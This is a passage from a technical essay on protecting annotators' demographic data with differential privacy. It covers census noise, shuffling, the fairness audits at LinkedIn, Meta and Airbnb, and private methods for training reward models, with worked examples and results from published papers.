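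Weaker noise still distorts estimates for very small groups. Suppose a question has six categories and ε is 4.5, the setting LinkedIn has used. About 95% of reports are then true. In a group of 1%, or 200 people among 20,000, 189 members would report their group correctly, but 208 other people would falsely report belonging to it. Under half of the apparent members would be real, and the measured preference for A would be 54% instead of 70%. Correcting for this raises the standard error from 3.2 points to 5.5, so the developer would need nearly three times as many people to match the precision available without noise. For a group of 5%, the developer would need only about 40% more people.

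### Evidence from the US census

The largest test of privacy noise on small groups is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau, a trusted central holder, added noise to many of the counts it published. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) made the first independent evaluation of this system and the older one, which swapped records between places, in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*. They found that the raw noisy counts were too noisy to use without statistical modelling, especially for Hispanic and multiracial populations. After the Bureau's further processing, the final counts were much better. Their errors were generally no greater than the census's other errors, though they could be relatively large in places with few people.

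Privacy noise had very little effect on larger areas. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) examined the districts that elect state legislators and members of Congress. In the overwhelming majority, including all those designed for more than 32,000 people, the noise changed the population by well under 1%. The paper also cites earlier findings that the errors were related to how racially uniform an area was. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (2022) explains that the noise is larger relative to small counts than to large ones. This makes small areas a particular concern for health researchers, who divide cases of a disease by the population to get a rate.

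*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) argues that the census's failure to count some people matters more than privacy noise. In simulations it cites, such errors were much more important than noise for counties, and about as large for census blocks, the smallest areas. Critics of the Bureau who look only at noise can overstate the damage it does. False answers and refusals are the equivalent errors in preference data. In the earlier example, refusals related to preference moved the small group's result by more than 13 points, far more than central noise would.

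The census evidence applies mainly to central noise. It supports the calculation above, in which a trusted data holder can protect a group of 1,000 with almost no loss of accuracy but can't do the same for a group of 30. It doesn't show that adding noise on each annotator's device would be equally harmless.

### Recruiting more members

Oversampling a small group means making its share of the annotators larger than its share of the population. It works unusually well against attribute noise, because replacing non-members with members also removes some of the annotators who contribute noise. If the invented study still had 20,000 annotators but 4,000 of them belonged to the small group, the standard error with randomised attributes would fall from 7.9 points to 2.0. Without privacy noise, the same change would only halve the standard error.

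Oversampling is hard to combine with randomised attributes because somebody has to know who belongs to a group in order to recruit its members. Petrova and colleagues oversampled for HUMAINE, but they had no privacy noise and could use Prolific's records to find people. If the platform already has that information, it can invite 4,000 members and 16,000 others to the same study without telling the collector who belongs to the group. Recruiting only through a mosque or a pensioners' club would reveal membership to the collector, and the people it reached might not be typical of the group.

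Oversampling also makes group members easier to identify, even though the formal privacy guarantee stays the same. When the group makes up 20% of annotators, an annotator whose report indicates membership at ε = 1 has a 40% chance of belonging to it, compared with 12.5% in the original study.

### Merging groups and borrowing from the average

Merging categories reduces the standard error just as sharply. Under attribute noise, the earlier example of merging the small group with 3,000 people who share the majority's preferences would have a standard error of 1.9 points. But the merged category's 47.5% is 22.5 points too low as an estimate for the small group. Merging groups of these sizes makes the estimate for the small group more accurate only if the two groups' true preferences are within about 10 points, and a developer can rarely learn that from the noisy data.

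A less drastic option than merging small groups is to report them in less detail. *SafeTab-H* (2025) describes how the Census Bureau does this for its detailed tables on racial and ethnic groups, where each group's population determines how fine a breakdown it gets. A developer could similarly report a large group's preferences by age and country but give only one overall figure for a small group. Unlike merging, this keeps the small group's results separate from those of other groups.

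Hierarchical models, like the one behind HUMAINE, borrow strength from the rest of the data. In a simple version, the model replaces a group's own estimate with

λ × (group's estimate) + (1 − λ) × (overall average), where λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here SE is the group's standard error and τ is how much groups typically differ from the average. The noisier a group's estimate, the smaller λ becomes and the closer the result moves to the average. Suppose τ is 10 points, the small group's own estimate is 70%, and the overall average is 41.5%.

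| Noise, at ε = 1 for each randomised answer | λ | Estimate after pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | 69% |
| Labels | 0.90 | 67% |
| Attribute | 0.62 | 59% |
| Both, separately | 0.29 | 50% |

When both are randomised separately, a clear preference for A turns into an even split. Pooling makes the estimates for this group worse. Under attribute noise, it raises the typical error from about 8 points to about 12, because the pull towards the average outweighs the reduction in noise. Pooling is still sensible for reducing the average error over many groups, since most groups are fairly close to the average. But groups with unusual preferences are the main reason for collecting group labels, so a developer who uses such a model should publish the unpooled estimates beside the pooled ones.

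### Shuffling the reports

Shuffling comes between the local and central approaches. Each device randomises its answer lightly and encrypts it so that only the collector can read it. A separate party, the shuffler, gathers the encrypted reports, removes anything that shows who sent them and passes them on in random order, so the collector can't tell whose they are.

Shuffling unrandomised answers gives no differential privacy, as *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) points out. Combined with even light noise it gives a lot, because every report has others to hide among. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, explain why. If each device uses a local budget of ε₀, then any other person's report has a chance of at least e^(−ε₀) of acting as a "clone", meaning a report that could equally well have come from the person an attacker is looking for. At ε₀ = 4.1, the invented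 study would supply about 330 clones. Feldman and colleagues proved that the shuffled reports together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln(1 + [(e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)] × [8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n]),

provided that ε₀ isn't too large for the number of people (for 20,000 people and δ of one in a million, the limit is about 4.5). At that δ, a local budget of 1 gives a shuffled ε of about 0.16. Working backwards, a target of ε = 1 allows a local budget of about 4.1.

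Shuffling greatly reduces the standard error for the small group. With a shuffler, if each device randomises the combination of group and preference at ε₀ = 4.1, the standard error is 2.1 points. Protecting both at a total of ε = 1 without a shuffler gives about 15 points, and a trusted central holder achieves 1.5. A group making up 1% of annotators would still have a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 3.2 without noise.

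Annotators no longer have to trust the collector with their true answers, but they do have to trust that the shuffler and the collector won't collude. If the two collude, only the local budget of 4.1 remains, and a single report could multiply an observer's odds by up to 60. Annotators would still have more protection than they do when a central holder is dishonest.

The calculation also relies on all 20,000 people judging the same two answers, which rarely happens in real preference data. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so a report that included its prompt would be identifiable even after shuffling. Shuffling therefore suits a fixed set of audit questions that thousands of people answer, and is much less useful for collecting the varied comparisons that train a reward model.

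### Reporting an interval or nothing

When none of these remedies is enough, the developer can still report the uncertainty. If the small group's estimate were 70%, its 95% interval would be 63% to 77% with randomised labels and 55% to 85% with a randomised attribute. In both cases, the developer could conclude that the group prefers A. With group and preference randomised separately, the interval would run from about 40% to 100%, so the developer couldn't tell which answer the group prefers.

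It is better to decide what accuracy is acceptable before collecting data. *SafeTab-P* (2025) describes a Census Bureau system that must meet margins of error set in advance, which can differ by population group. Those margins cover only the privacy noise, but an annotation project should also include sampling error, which is often larger.

A developer might withhold any estimate with a margin of error above 10 points. Under central noise, this decision has to depend on the noisy count of group members. If the data holder withheld results whenever the true count fell below 100, publishing a figure could reveal that a particular person had taken part. The decision also shouldn't depend on whether the estimate looks surprising, since that would remove the groups whose preferences differ most. The results should list each withheld group by name with the note "too few people to tell", so that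 readers don't mistake the gap for a finding that the group is satisfied.

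## Keeping attributes and preferences in separate hands

Central noise barely reduces accuracy for a group of 1,000 annotators, but it requires one organisation to hold everybody's group and choices together. To avoid this, one party can keep the attributes and another the preferences, and they can compute totals for each group without showing each other their records. LinkedIn, Meta and Airbnb have each built a system along these lines to check whether their products treat ethnic groups equally. None of these systems trains a model on people's preferences, so they show how a developer could audit a chatbot but not how to train one.

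### LinkedIn's two teams

Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their ethnicity in its voluntary survey, and they aren't typical of the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company deals with this. Its responsible AI team does the testing and holds the ethnicity data, while a product team holds the scores and outcomes of the AI system being tested.

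The tester estimates ethnicity from surname and location, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each of six categories, it multiplies two figures from the 2010 US census:

P(ethnicity | surname, location) ∝ P(ethnicity | surname) × P(location | ethnicity).

It then scales the six results to add up to 1. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, give some mock results. Somebody called Diaz in one Californian postcode is 81% likely to be Hispanic and 13% likely to be white. LinkedIn never turns these figures into a single label. This person would count as 0.81 of a member in the Hispanic average and 0.13 of a member in the white one:

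group average = Σ (probability × score) / Σ probability.

A measurement runs as follows:

1. The tester applies randomised response to the self-reports. With six categories and ε = 4.5, 5.26% of them change to a false category.
2. It combines these with the surname and location estimates. It also lowers any probability above 82.5%, so that nobody can spot a self-report by its certainty.
3. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities under separate keys, sends both to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
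4. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own table, with encrypted IDs and encrypted scores.
5. The tester adds its key to the product team's IDs. The order of the two keys makes no difference, just as (x^a)^b equals (x^b)^a, so each member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The tester matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
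6. The tester decrypts the probabilities but can't read the scores. The scores use additive homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by a known number, without decrypting them. The tester uses this to compute the top and bottom of the fraction above, then multiplies both by the same random number.
7. The product team decrypts the two results and divides them. The random number cancels, leaving the group's average.

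Both teams keep their keys only in working memory and delete them, along with all data on individual members, when the job ends. To get confidence intervals, the system repeats the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples of the rows.

### What LinkedIn found, and what it might miss

Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted arithmetic on 40,000 synthetic search queries. They set the true difference in relevance between neighbouring results in advance, and the system recovered all nine differences to within 0.0003. This shows that encryption barely reduces accuracy. The check did not test the ethnicity estimates, because the synthetic probabilities were random and unrelated to the outcomes.

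The estimates of group membership are the weaker part. Suppose that in the invented study 600 of the small group's 1,000 members have names and locations typical of the group, and so do 900 other people. Everyone with that profile gets a 40% probability of membership, and everyone else gets about 2%. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the weighted average still puts the group's preference for A at 47.5% instead of 70%, because most of the weight goes to people outside the group. The estimated gap between the groups is about 6 points instead of 30.

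LinkedIn has published two production measurements:

- *Ranking members.* The team combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one category and looked for signs that the system ranked them too low or too high. It found no statistically significant bias in the top six ranks.
- *Recommending items.* The team compared the quality of recommendations across all six categories. The 96% confidence intervals overlapped, which LinkedIn classes as low bias.

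Neither result is strong evidence of equal treatment. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain estimates make real gaps look smaller. Their intervals also leave out the error in those estimates. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a demanding test too, since two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. In the second measurement, every group's score was less than 80% of the overall score, probably because the test had to exclude members outside the United States and in some states with strict privacy laws.

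The method would also be hard to use elsewhere. It needs census tables with agreed categories, which Europe lacks, and surnames are poor predictors of politics or age. A developer who pays annotators can ask them for this information directly.

LinkedIn considered and rejected several other designs:

- Inferring ethnicity from the affiliations members express would have assigned a group to each person, on unreliable evidence.
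- Statistically correcting the 6% sample got the direction of bias right but not its size, and would have needed recalibrating for every AI system.
- Putting all the data in one isolated place would have meant storing sensitive records and computing on them directly.
- Storing randomised self-reports in encrypted form would have left some members permanently attached to a false ethnicity, and analysts would still have had to decrypt identifiable records.

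Computing time is a minor obstacle. Badrinarayanan and colleagues matched two tables of 20 million rows in under an hour. Testing the software was much harder, because many faults appear only when both parties' programs interact. Osoba and colleagues estimated that testing costs at least ten times as much as it does for a comparable single-party system.

The main weakness is that both teams work for the same company. If they pooled their data before deleting it, they would have each member's ethnicity probabilities beside that member's scores. The noise added to the self-reports would do little to protect members. Osoba and colleagues call it local differential privacy, but LinkedIn already has the true survey answers, and at ε = 4.5 a single report can multiply an observer's odds about a member's ethnicity by 90. LinkedIn also refuses to store the randomised table, so it presumably draws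 fresh noise for each measurement, and somebody who kept several tables could average that noise away. Osoba and colleagues concede that 4.5 is high and rely mainly on encryption, deletion and internal rules.

### Meta's outside institutions

Meta involved other organisations in a survey it announced in July 2022. A notice on Instagram invited American users to state their race or ethnicity on a separate website. A later update to *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) names the polling company YouGov as the survey's administrator.

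Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes a survey in which each respondent received a random ID. YouGov had the answers under these IDs but didn't know which accounts the IDs belonged to. Meta knew which ID belonged to which account but never received the answers. YouGov split each answer into random-looking shares and distributed them among outside "facilitators": Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and the technology company Oasis Labs. YouGov was to delete the original answers within 30 days of uploading the shares.

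To compare groups, Meta encrypted a number for each respondent, such as a classifier's score, and sent it to the facilitators. They computed the total for a chosen group, added noise for differential privacy and returned the result, which only Meta could decrypt.

Until YouGov deleted its copy, YouGov and Meta could together have linked every answer to an account. After that, the facilitators could have recovered the answers only by pooling all their shares, so one honest facilitator would have been enough to prevent it. They would still have needed Meta to link the answers to accounts.

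### Airbnb's perceived race

Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts turned guests away because of their race. Hosts see a guest's first name and photo, so Airbnb paid a research partner to judge what race hosts would perceive. Airbnb had considered estimating race from surnames and locations, a method LinkedIn later adopted, but found it too inaccurate for this purpose.

*Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2022) describes the system, Project Lighthouse. Airbnb first makes guests' booking records k-anonymous, meaning at least k guests share each combination of values that appears. For example, with k = 2, if one guest has one acceptance and one rejection, and another has one acceptance and two rejections, both records might become one acceptance and 1.5 rejections. Airbnb uses k = 5 and removes outliers that don't fit any group.

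The partner receives names and photos under random IDs, in a file that only it can decrypt, and never sees the bookings. Its staff return a perceived race for each ID. Airbnb joins the two files, then changes some labels at random so that every set of matching records contains at least two races. Finally, it deletes the IDs.

Airbnb ran simulations with 400,000 booking requests to test how well it could detect a policy that narrowed the gap between two groups by 1 percentage point. The average estimate was 0.97 points at k = 5 and 0.89 at k = 100, so the loss of accuracy was small. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) adds a check that compares the booking data before and after anonymising, without using anyone's race. A developer could use a similar check to find out whether a planned analysis would work before asking for sensitive attributes.

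Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that Lighthouse found guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white.

The privacy protection is weaker than differential privacy. If four of the five guests with matching records are Black, anyone who knows that a guest is among them can guess that guest's race with 80% confidence. K-anonymity would also work poorly for preference data. Two counts per guest are easy to average, but hardly any two annotators would make the same 67 choices, so forcing their records to match would erase most of the information in those choices.

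| System | Whom people must trust | What collusion would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | Two teams in one company to follow the procedure and delete data | Each member's scores beside an estimated or lightly randomised ethnicity |
| Meta | YouGov until it deletes the answers, then at least one facilitator | Each respondent's true answer, linked to an Instagram account |
| Airbnb | The research partner and Airbnb's anti-discrimination team | The perceived race of every guest in the sample, linked to an account |

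Even without collusion, an employee of Airbnb's partner could search for the photos online and identify some guests. Airbnb rated the likelihood of this attack as high.

### A version for preference data

A survey firm and an AI laboratory could use a simpler version of these designs to find out how often each group prefers a new model to an old one:

1. The firm recruits annotators, asks for their demographic group and gives each of them a random ID.
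2. The annotators make their comparisons on the laboratory's website under that ID. The laboratory doesn't ask about their group, and the firm doesn't see their choices.
3. The laboratory codes each choice as 1 if the annotator preferred the new model and 0 otherwise. It encrypts these numbers and sends them to the firm with the IDs.
4. The firm adds up the encrypted numbers for each group without being able to read them. It adds noise to each total and returns it with a noisy count of the group's members.
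5. The laboratory decrypts each total and divides it by the count, which gives the new model's win rate in that group.

In the hypothetical study, the small group's win rate would be as accurate as if one trusted party held all the data and added the same noise, but nobody would hold both the annotators' groups and their choices. If each annotator makes many comparisons, the laboratory can send one average per person, so that each person still changes a total by at most 1.

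However, the laboratory pays the firm, and if the two colluded they would know every annotator's true group and choices. The firm could reduce this risk by splitting the attributes among outside institutions, as YouGov did and as the job seekers in He and colleagues' survey preferred. Annotators' devices could also randomise their group lightly before the firm sees it, but this would require a somewhat larger sample.

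Separate custody doesn't stop the laboratory from inferring an annotator's group from the choices and prompts it already holds. It also fails if the laboratory orders a batch of annotators from only one group.

### Why exact totals still need noise

Encryption hides the inputs to a calculation but not what the result reveals. If the firm returns exact totals for the small group, and the laboratory asks again after one annotator in the group withdraws, the difference between the two totals reveals that annotator's answers.

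| | Members | Members who chose A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the withdrawal | 1,000 | 700 |
| After the withdrawal | 999 | 699 |

Anyone who knows who withdrew can now see that this person belonged to the group and chose A. This is a differencing attack. A rule against reporting on fewer than 100 people wouldn't prevent it, because both totals cover about a thousand people.

With noise at ε = 1, the two member counts might come back as 1,003 and 998, or as 997 and 1,001. The noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4, which is enough to hide one person. The annotator who withdrew contributed only to the first pair of totals, so comparing them could raise an attacker's estimate of that person's membership from 5% to 12.5% at most. Everyone else contributed to both pairs and has used twice as much of the privacy budget, so the firm has to track what it has released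 and eventually stop answering.

Even if nobody withdrew, a dishonest laboratory could encrypt a 1 for one annotator and a 0 for the other 19,999, then ask for the small group's total. An exact total of 1 would mean that the annotator belongs to the group. Adding noise to the total would hide this too, unless the laboratory encrypted a million instead of a 1. The firm can't read the encrypted numbers, so it should require a cryptographic proof that each one lies between 0 and 1.

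LinkedIn requires a minimum number of records for its totals and forbids product teams from repeating a measurement with only a few entries changed, but it adds no noise to the totals. Osoba and colleagues argue that adding noise to the self-reports gives a stronger guarantee than Meta's noise on the output, because it protects people before any computation. Adding noise at that stage is stronger, but the amount of protection depends on ε, and LinkedIn's ε gives little. Rules like LinkedIn's may be enough between colleagues supervised by the same employer. Two separate companies would do better to use noise, since neither can easily check what the other does with the results.

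### Who decides what to measure

These systems limit what an organisation can learn about individuals, but they leave it free to choose the groups, the questions and what to do with the answers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, held two meetings where experts discussed Apple's use of differential privacy to check for bias when people add identity cards to their iPhones. According to the non-profit's *Eyes Off My Data*, the experts concluded that private data collection is "on its own, insufficient" to deal with the harms of algorithmic bias. They also thought it did not fully address the harms of collecting demographic data.

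One concern is that a perfectly private survey can still force people into categories they reject, or use a definition of fairness that ignores the harm they experience. The report's main chapter, *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics as an Algorithmic Fairness Technique*, recommends that organisations pay community groups to help choose definitions, categories and permitted queries.

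The same argument applies to the privacy budget. Some small communities might accept less privacy to get a usable result. Raising ε from 1 to 2, for example, would halve the 11-point error that central noise adds to the result for PRISM's Muslim participants. Muslims may well disagree about whether that is worthwhile, but they have a better claim to decide than an engineer does. Deletion dates involve a similar choice. If a company keeps answers for only 30 days, the members of a small religious group must all take part in the same month, or there will be too few of them to analyse.

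Companies answer such objections mostly with consent, time limits and internal review. Apple asks people to opt in, uses their data for 90 days and supervises the queries. LinkedIn lets members opt out and requires approval for each new measurement. Meta consulted civil rights groups and set up a review committee that includes its own civil rights staff. Airbnb developed Lighthouse with civil rights and privacy organisations. These are real safeguards, but a company that consults outside groups still makes the final decision.

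Splitting the data could let communities block harmful uses of it, not just advise on them. In a design like Meta's, the shares are useless unless every facilitator cooperates. An organisation that represents annotators could therefore block any query it considered harmful, if it held one of the shares and its contract allowed it to refuse. Meta chose Texas Southern University, a historically Black university, and the University of Central Florida, which serves many Hispanic students, as facilitators partly because of the communities they serve. Its description doesn't mention a right to refuse queries.

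## Training a reward model with differential privacy

LinkedIn, Meta and Airbnb needed only totals for each group. Protecting annotators' privacy is harder with a reward model, because training uses every comparison, often several times, and the finished model may retain information about any of them. A developer can add noise at several stages, and the choice of stage determines who still has the true labels and what is safe to release.

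| Where the noise goes | Who has the true labels | Safe to publish the reward model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference labels | Only the annotator, if their own device adds the noise | Yes |
| Gradients during training | The developer | Yes |
| The training loss or the finished weights | The developer | Yes |
| Scores, each time a chatbot picks an answer | The developer | No |

### Learning from randomised labels

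If annotators' devices randomise their labels, ordinary training produces scores that are too close together. In the invented study at ε = 1, about 59% of the small group's reports favour A instead of 70%, so the trained reward difference is +0.37 instead of +0.85. With a single question, the collector could correct the percentage directly. A real dataset has thousands of prompts, many of them judged by only one person, so the correction has to go into the training loss.

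Let loss(y) be the ordinary loss on label y, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to y. Let q be the keep rate, 73.1% at ε = 1. For a reported label y, the corrected loss is

[q·loss(y) − (1 − q)·loss(opposite y)] / (2q − 1).

Suppose an annotator truly prefers A. The device reports A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, so the expected corrected loss is

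{q·[q·loss(A) − (1 − q)·loss(B)] + (1 − q)·[q·loss(B) − (1 − q)·loss(A)]} / (2q − 1).

The two loss(B) terms cancel, leaving loss(A) times [q² − (1 − q)²] / (2q − 1), a fraction that equals 1. So the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the true labels. At ε = 1, the corrected loss is 1.58·loss(y) − 0.58·loss(opposite y), with the same two weights used to correct the reports of group membership.

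Chowdhury and colleagues train with this corrected loss, leaving out the constant divisor. They also analysed a simpler method, which fits the probability of the *reported* label, q·σ(d) + (1 − q)·(1 − σ(d)), where d is the difference between the two scores. Their guarantee for the simpler method holds only if ε is larger than the biggest score difference the model allows, a restriction the corrected loss doesn't have. For example, a model that can express an 88% preference, which is a score difference of 2, would need an ε above 2.

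Unlike ordinary loss, the corrected loss can fall below zero, and it keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows. A flexible model could therefore fit individual false labels by pushing its scores towards infinity. To prevent this, the developer has to limit the scores or the weights, as Chowdhury and colleagues do in their proofs.

### What label noise costs

Chowdhury and colleagues study a reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of d features, which could come from a pretrained language model. With n labels, privacy adds an error in the estimated weights of order

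- (1 / (e^ε − 1))·√(d/n) if each annotator randomises their own label
- poly(d) / (εn) if a trusted developer adds the noise, where poly(d) is some power of d.

In the local version, a model with four times as many features needs four times as many labels for the same privacy error. No local method can achieve an error more than a constant factor lower. The central version adds a single random term to the whole training loss. Tightening ε from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the local error by about 16 and the central error by 10. Training a separate model on the small group's 1,000 labels instead of all 20,000 multiplies the local error by 4.5 and the central error by 20, though the central error starts much lower.

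These formulas describe the reward model, but a developer cares more about the chatbot trained with it. That training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' answers. Wu, Thareja and colleagues proved that with this penalty and locally randomised labels, the chatbot's shortfall from the best possible one is of order 1 / ((e^ε − 1)²·n), and that no method can do better. The shortfall depends on the square of the reward model's error, so ten times as many labels reduce the shortfall about tenfold.

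Their analysis also gives a handy rule: n randomised labels are worth about (2q − 1)²·n true ones.

| ε per label | What 20,000 labels are worth | What the small group's 1,000 are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 60 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 210 |
| 2 | 11,600 | 580 |

Wu, Thareja and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, using 38,821 training comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant. The starting model had a win rate of 0.538 on 2,313 test comparisons. Private training gave 0.530 at ε = 0.1, 0.554 at ε = 0.5 and 0.607 at ε = 2, while ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) without privacy reached 0.704. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, so only the result at ε = 2 is a clear improvement over the starting model. Privacy noise may not explain the whole gap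 between the private runs and DPO, because the private runs also used a separate reward model and a different training algorithm.

### DP-SGD, step by step

DP-SGD leaves the labels alone and adds noise during training:

1. Pick a random batch of comparisons.
2. For each comparison, compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss.
3. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to C. This is called clipping.
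4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to every entry, with a standard deviation of s·C.
5. Divide by the batch size, move the weights a small step against the result, and start again.

Clipping keeps any one comparison from changing the sum by more than C, so noise proportional to C can hide its effect. Software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and calculates the s needed for a target ε. Choosing batches at random greatly reduces the privacy loss, because any one comparison is absent from most of them.

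Because training adds noise to every weight, the noise's total size grows with the square root of the number of weights. Suppose C and s are both 1 and the batch has 500 comparisons. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. If training changes 2,000 weights, the noise has a length of about 0.09. If it changes a million, the noise has a length of 2, at least twice that of the average gradient. Small batches are just as harmful because they also increase the noise, which has a length of about 11 with 2,000 weights and a batch of 4.

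*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses DP-SGD only to train the reward model, which is a small final layer on top of a frozen language model. The chatbot's answers then depend on the annotators' data only through the private reward model, so improving them doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. To improve them, the chatbot generates several candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score from the reward model.

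Clipping also distorts the training of a reward model less than it distorts DPO. A reward model's gradient is the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so its length has a known limit. DPO's gradient depends on the logarithm of an answer's probability, which can change without limit as that probability approaches zero, so clipping distorts many of the updates.

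Cho and Sun trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, on 32,000 HH-RLHF comparisons and tested it on 8,000 more. They compared their method with private DPO and with a pipeline that splits the data between a private reward model and private chatbot training. The figures show how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher score.

| ε | Private DPO | Reward model and chatbot both private | Private reward model only |
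| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 58.9% |
| 1 | 51.9% | 52.9% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 52.8% | 59.7% |

The first two columns use the chatbot's own probability for each answer as its score, while the last uses the reward model's score, so the last column isn't fully comparable with the others. A better reward model also doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. Accuracy barely changes with ε. Cho and Sun attribute this to the frozen language model, because less noise can't help if the model's features limit what the last layer can learn.

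In one example, the number of candidates affected whether the system refused a request for a chief executive's phone number. It returned an invented number when it had two or four candidates to choose from, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

The main advantage of DP-SGD for preference data is that it protects the whole comparison, including the prompt. Cho and Sun illustrate the need with a prompt in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area describes an early Parkinson's diagnosis. Hiding only which answer this person preferred would do little to protect their privacy.

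### Protecting everything one person contributed

DP-SGD as described protects each comparison individually, but many annotators supply dozens. The obvious extension is to average each person's gradients, then clip that average and add noise. A person with 50 comparisons then has no more influence on a step than a person with one.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues reduce the noise further with a method called AUP-RLHF. If people's preferences are similar, their average gradients lie close together, and increasingly so as each person supplies more comparisons. At each step, the algorithm:

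1. averages the gradients for each person in the batch;
2. runs a noisy test of whether most of these averages lie within a distance τ of each other, and stops training if they don't;
3. drops people whose averages are far from most of the others;
4. averages the rest and adds noise proportional to τ instead of the clipping limit.

In theory, τ shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person. More comparisons from each person therefore make the model more accurate, whereas under randomised response they make it less accurate.

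One experiment tested AUP-RLHF by training Gemma-2-2B to write summaries, using 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 simulated users. GPT-4 then compared the results with the starting model's summaries. AUP-RLHF's summaries won 39% of the time at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. At ε = 3, the stricter privacy setting, every private method tested produced worse summaries than the starting model, which had no preference training. But ε = 8 gives weak protection, since it lets an observer's odds about a person change by a factor of nearly 3,000. The privacy guarantee covers all of a person's labels but treats the prompts as public.

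AUP-RLHF's advantage over the simpler method depends on the privacy budget, ε. With 50 comparisons per person, AUP-RLHF needed about a quarter as much noise as the simpler method at ε = 8, but slightly more than the simpler method at ε = 1.

The algorithm's third step is a serious problem for group-labelled data because it always drops a person whose average gradient is near those of fewer than half the batch. Members of a group that makes up 5% of annotators could easily meet that condition if their preferences are unusual, depending on τ. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that everyone shares one underlying reward function, but developers collect group labels to check that assumption. A developer who wants to learn a minority's preferences should use the simpler method or train a separate model for the group.

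### Letting a model replace noisy labels

In *PROPS*, Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025) try to get more out of randomised labels by training in two stages. They randomise all the labels and train a first model on half of them. That model predicts the labels for the other half, and a formula combines each prediction with the corresponding randomised label. They then train again on the combined labels. The training causes no further privacy loss, because the true labels aren't used after the randomising.

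The formula needs the first model's error rate, which nobody can measure directly without true labels. Teku and colleagues infer it from how often the model disagrees with the randomised labels. If g is the known error rate of randomised response and μ is the rate of disagreement, the model's error rate is

(μ − g) / (1 − 2g).

At ε = 0.5, randomised response gives the wrong label 37.8% of the time. If the model's predictions differ from these labels 45.1% of the time, its error rate against the true labels is about 30%.

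The combining step weights each of the two labels by its source's error rate and keeps the label with the larger weight, so it always uses the source that is wrong less often and ignores the other. In the invented study at ε = 0.1, a first model that had learned to predict B for everyone would be wrong for 41.5% of annotators, and randomised response would be wrong for 47.5%. PROPS would therefore record B for all 10,000 people in the second half, including about 350 members of the small group who chose A.

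Teku and colleagues tested PROPS on three small models, with 355 million to about a billion weights. They used GPT-4 to compare answers from models trained with PROPS with those from models trained by the alternatives. The table shows how often PROPS won or tied across the models and datasets.

| ε | Against randomised response, AlpacaEval | Against randomised response, truthy-dpo | Against DP-SGD, HH-RLHF and truthy-dpo |
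| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47–55% | 62–72% | 55–81% |
| 0.5 | 65–86% | 56–71% | 59–67% |
| 1 | 59–84% | 46–63% | 51–66% |

Ties count in PROPS's favour here, so it may have lost more comparisons than it won even when its score is slightly above 50%. The DP-SGD runs used batches of only 4, which makes the noise far larger relative to the signal than necessary, so the last column probably makes PROPS look better than it is.

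The second stage also has only half the data. Under the error bound that Teku and colleagues prove, the model's labels make up for this only if fewer than about 46% of them are wrong at ε = 0.1, which is easy to achieve, or about 17% at ε = 1, which is hard. PROPS therefore looks most useful when the privacy budget per label is very small. An annotator with many labels also needs a small budget for each one. For 67 labels at ε = 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 6.7, and the refined rule that Teku and colleagues use gives about 4.6, with a δ of one in 100,000.

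### Adding noise when the chatbot chooses

A developer who already has an ordinary reward model can protect its training data without retraining the model, provided the model stays secret. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a way to do this called PrivBoN, which modifies best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Before choosing, PrivBoN adds to each score a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution of scale 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data could change any score.

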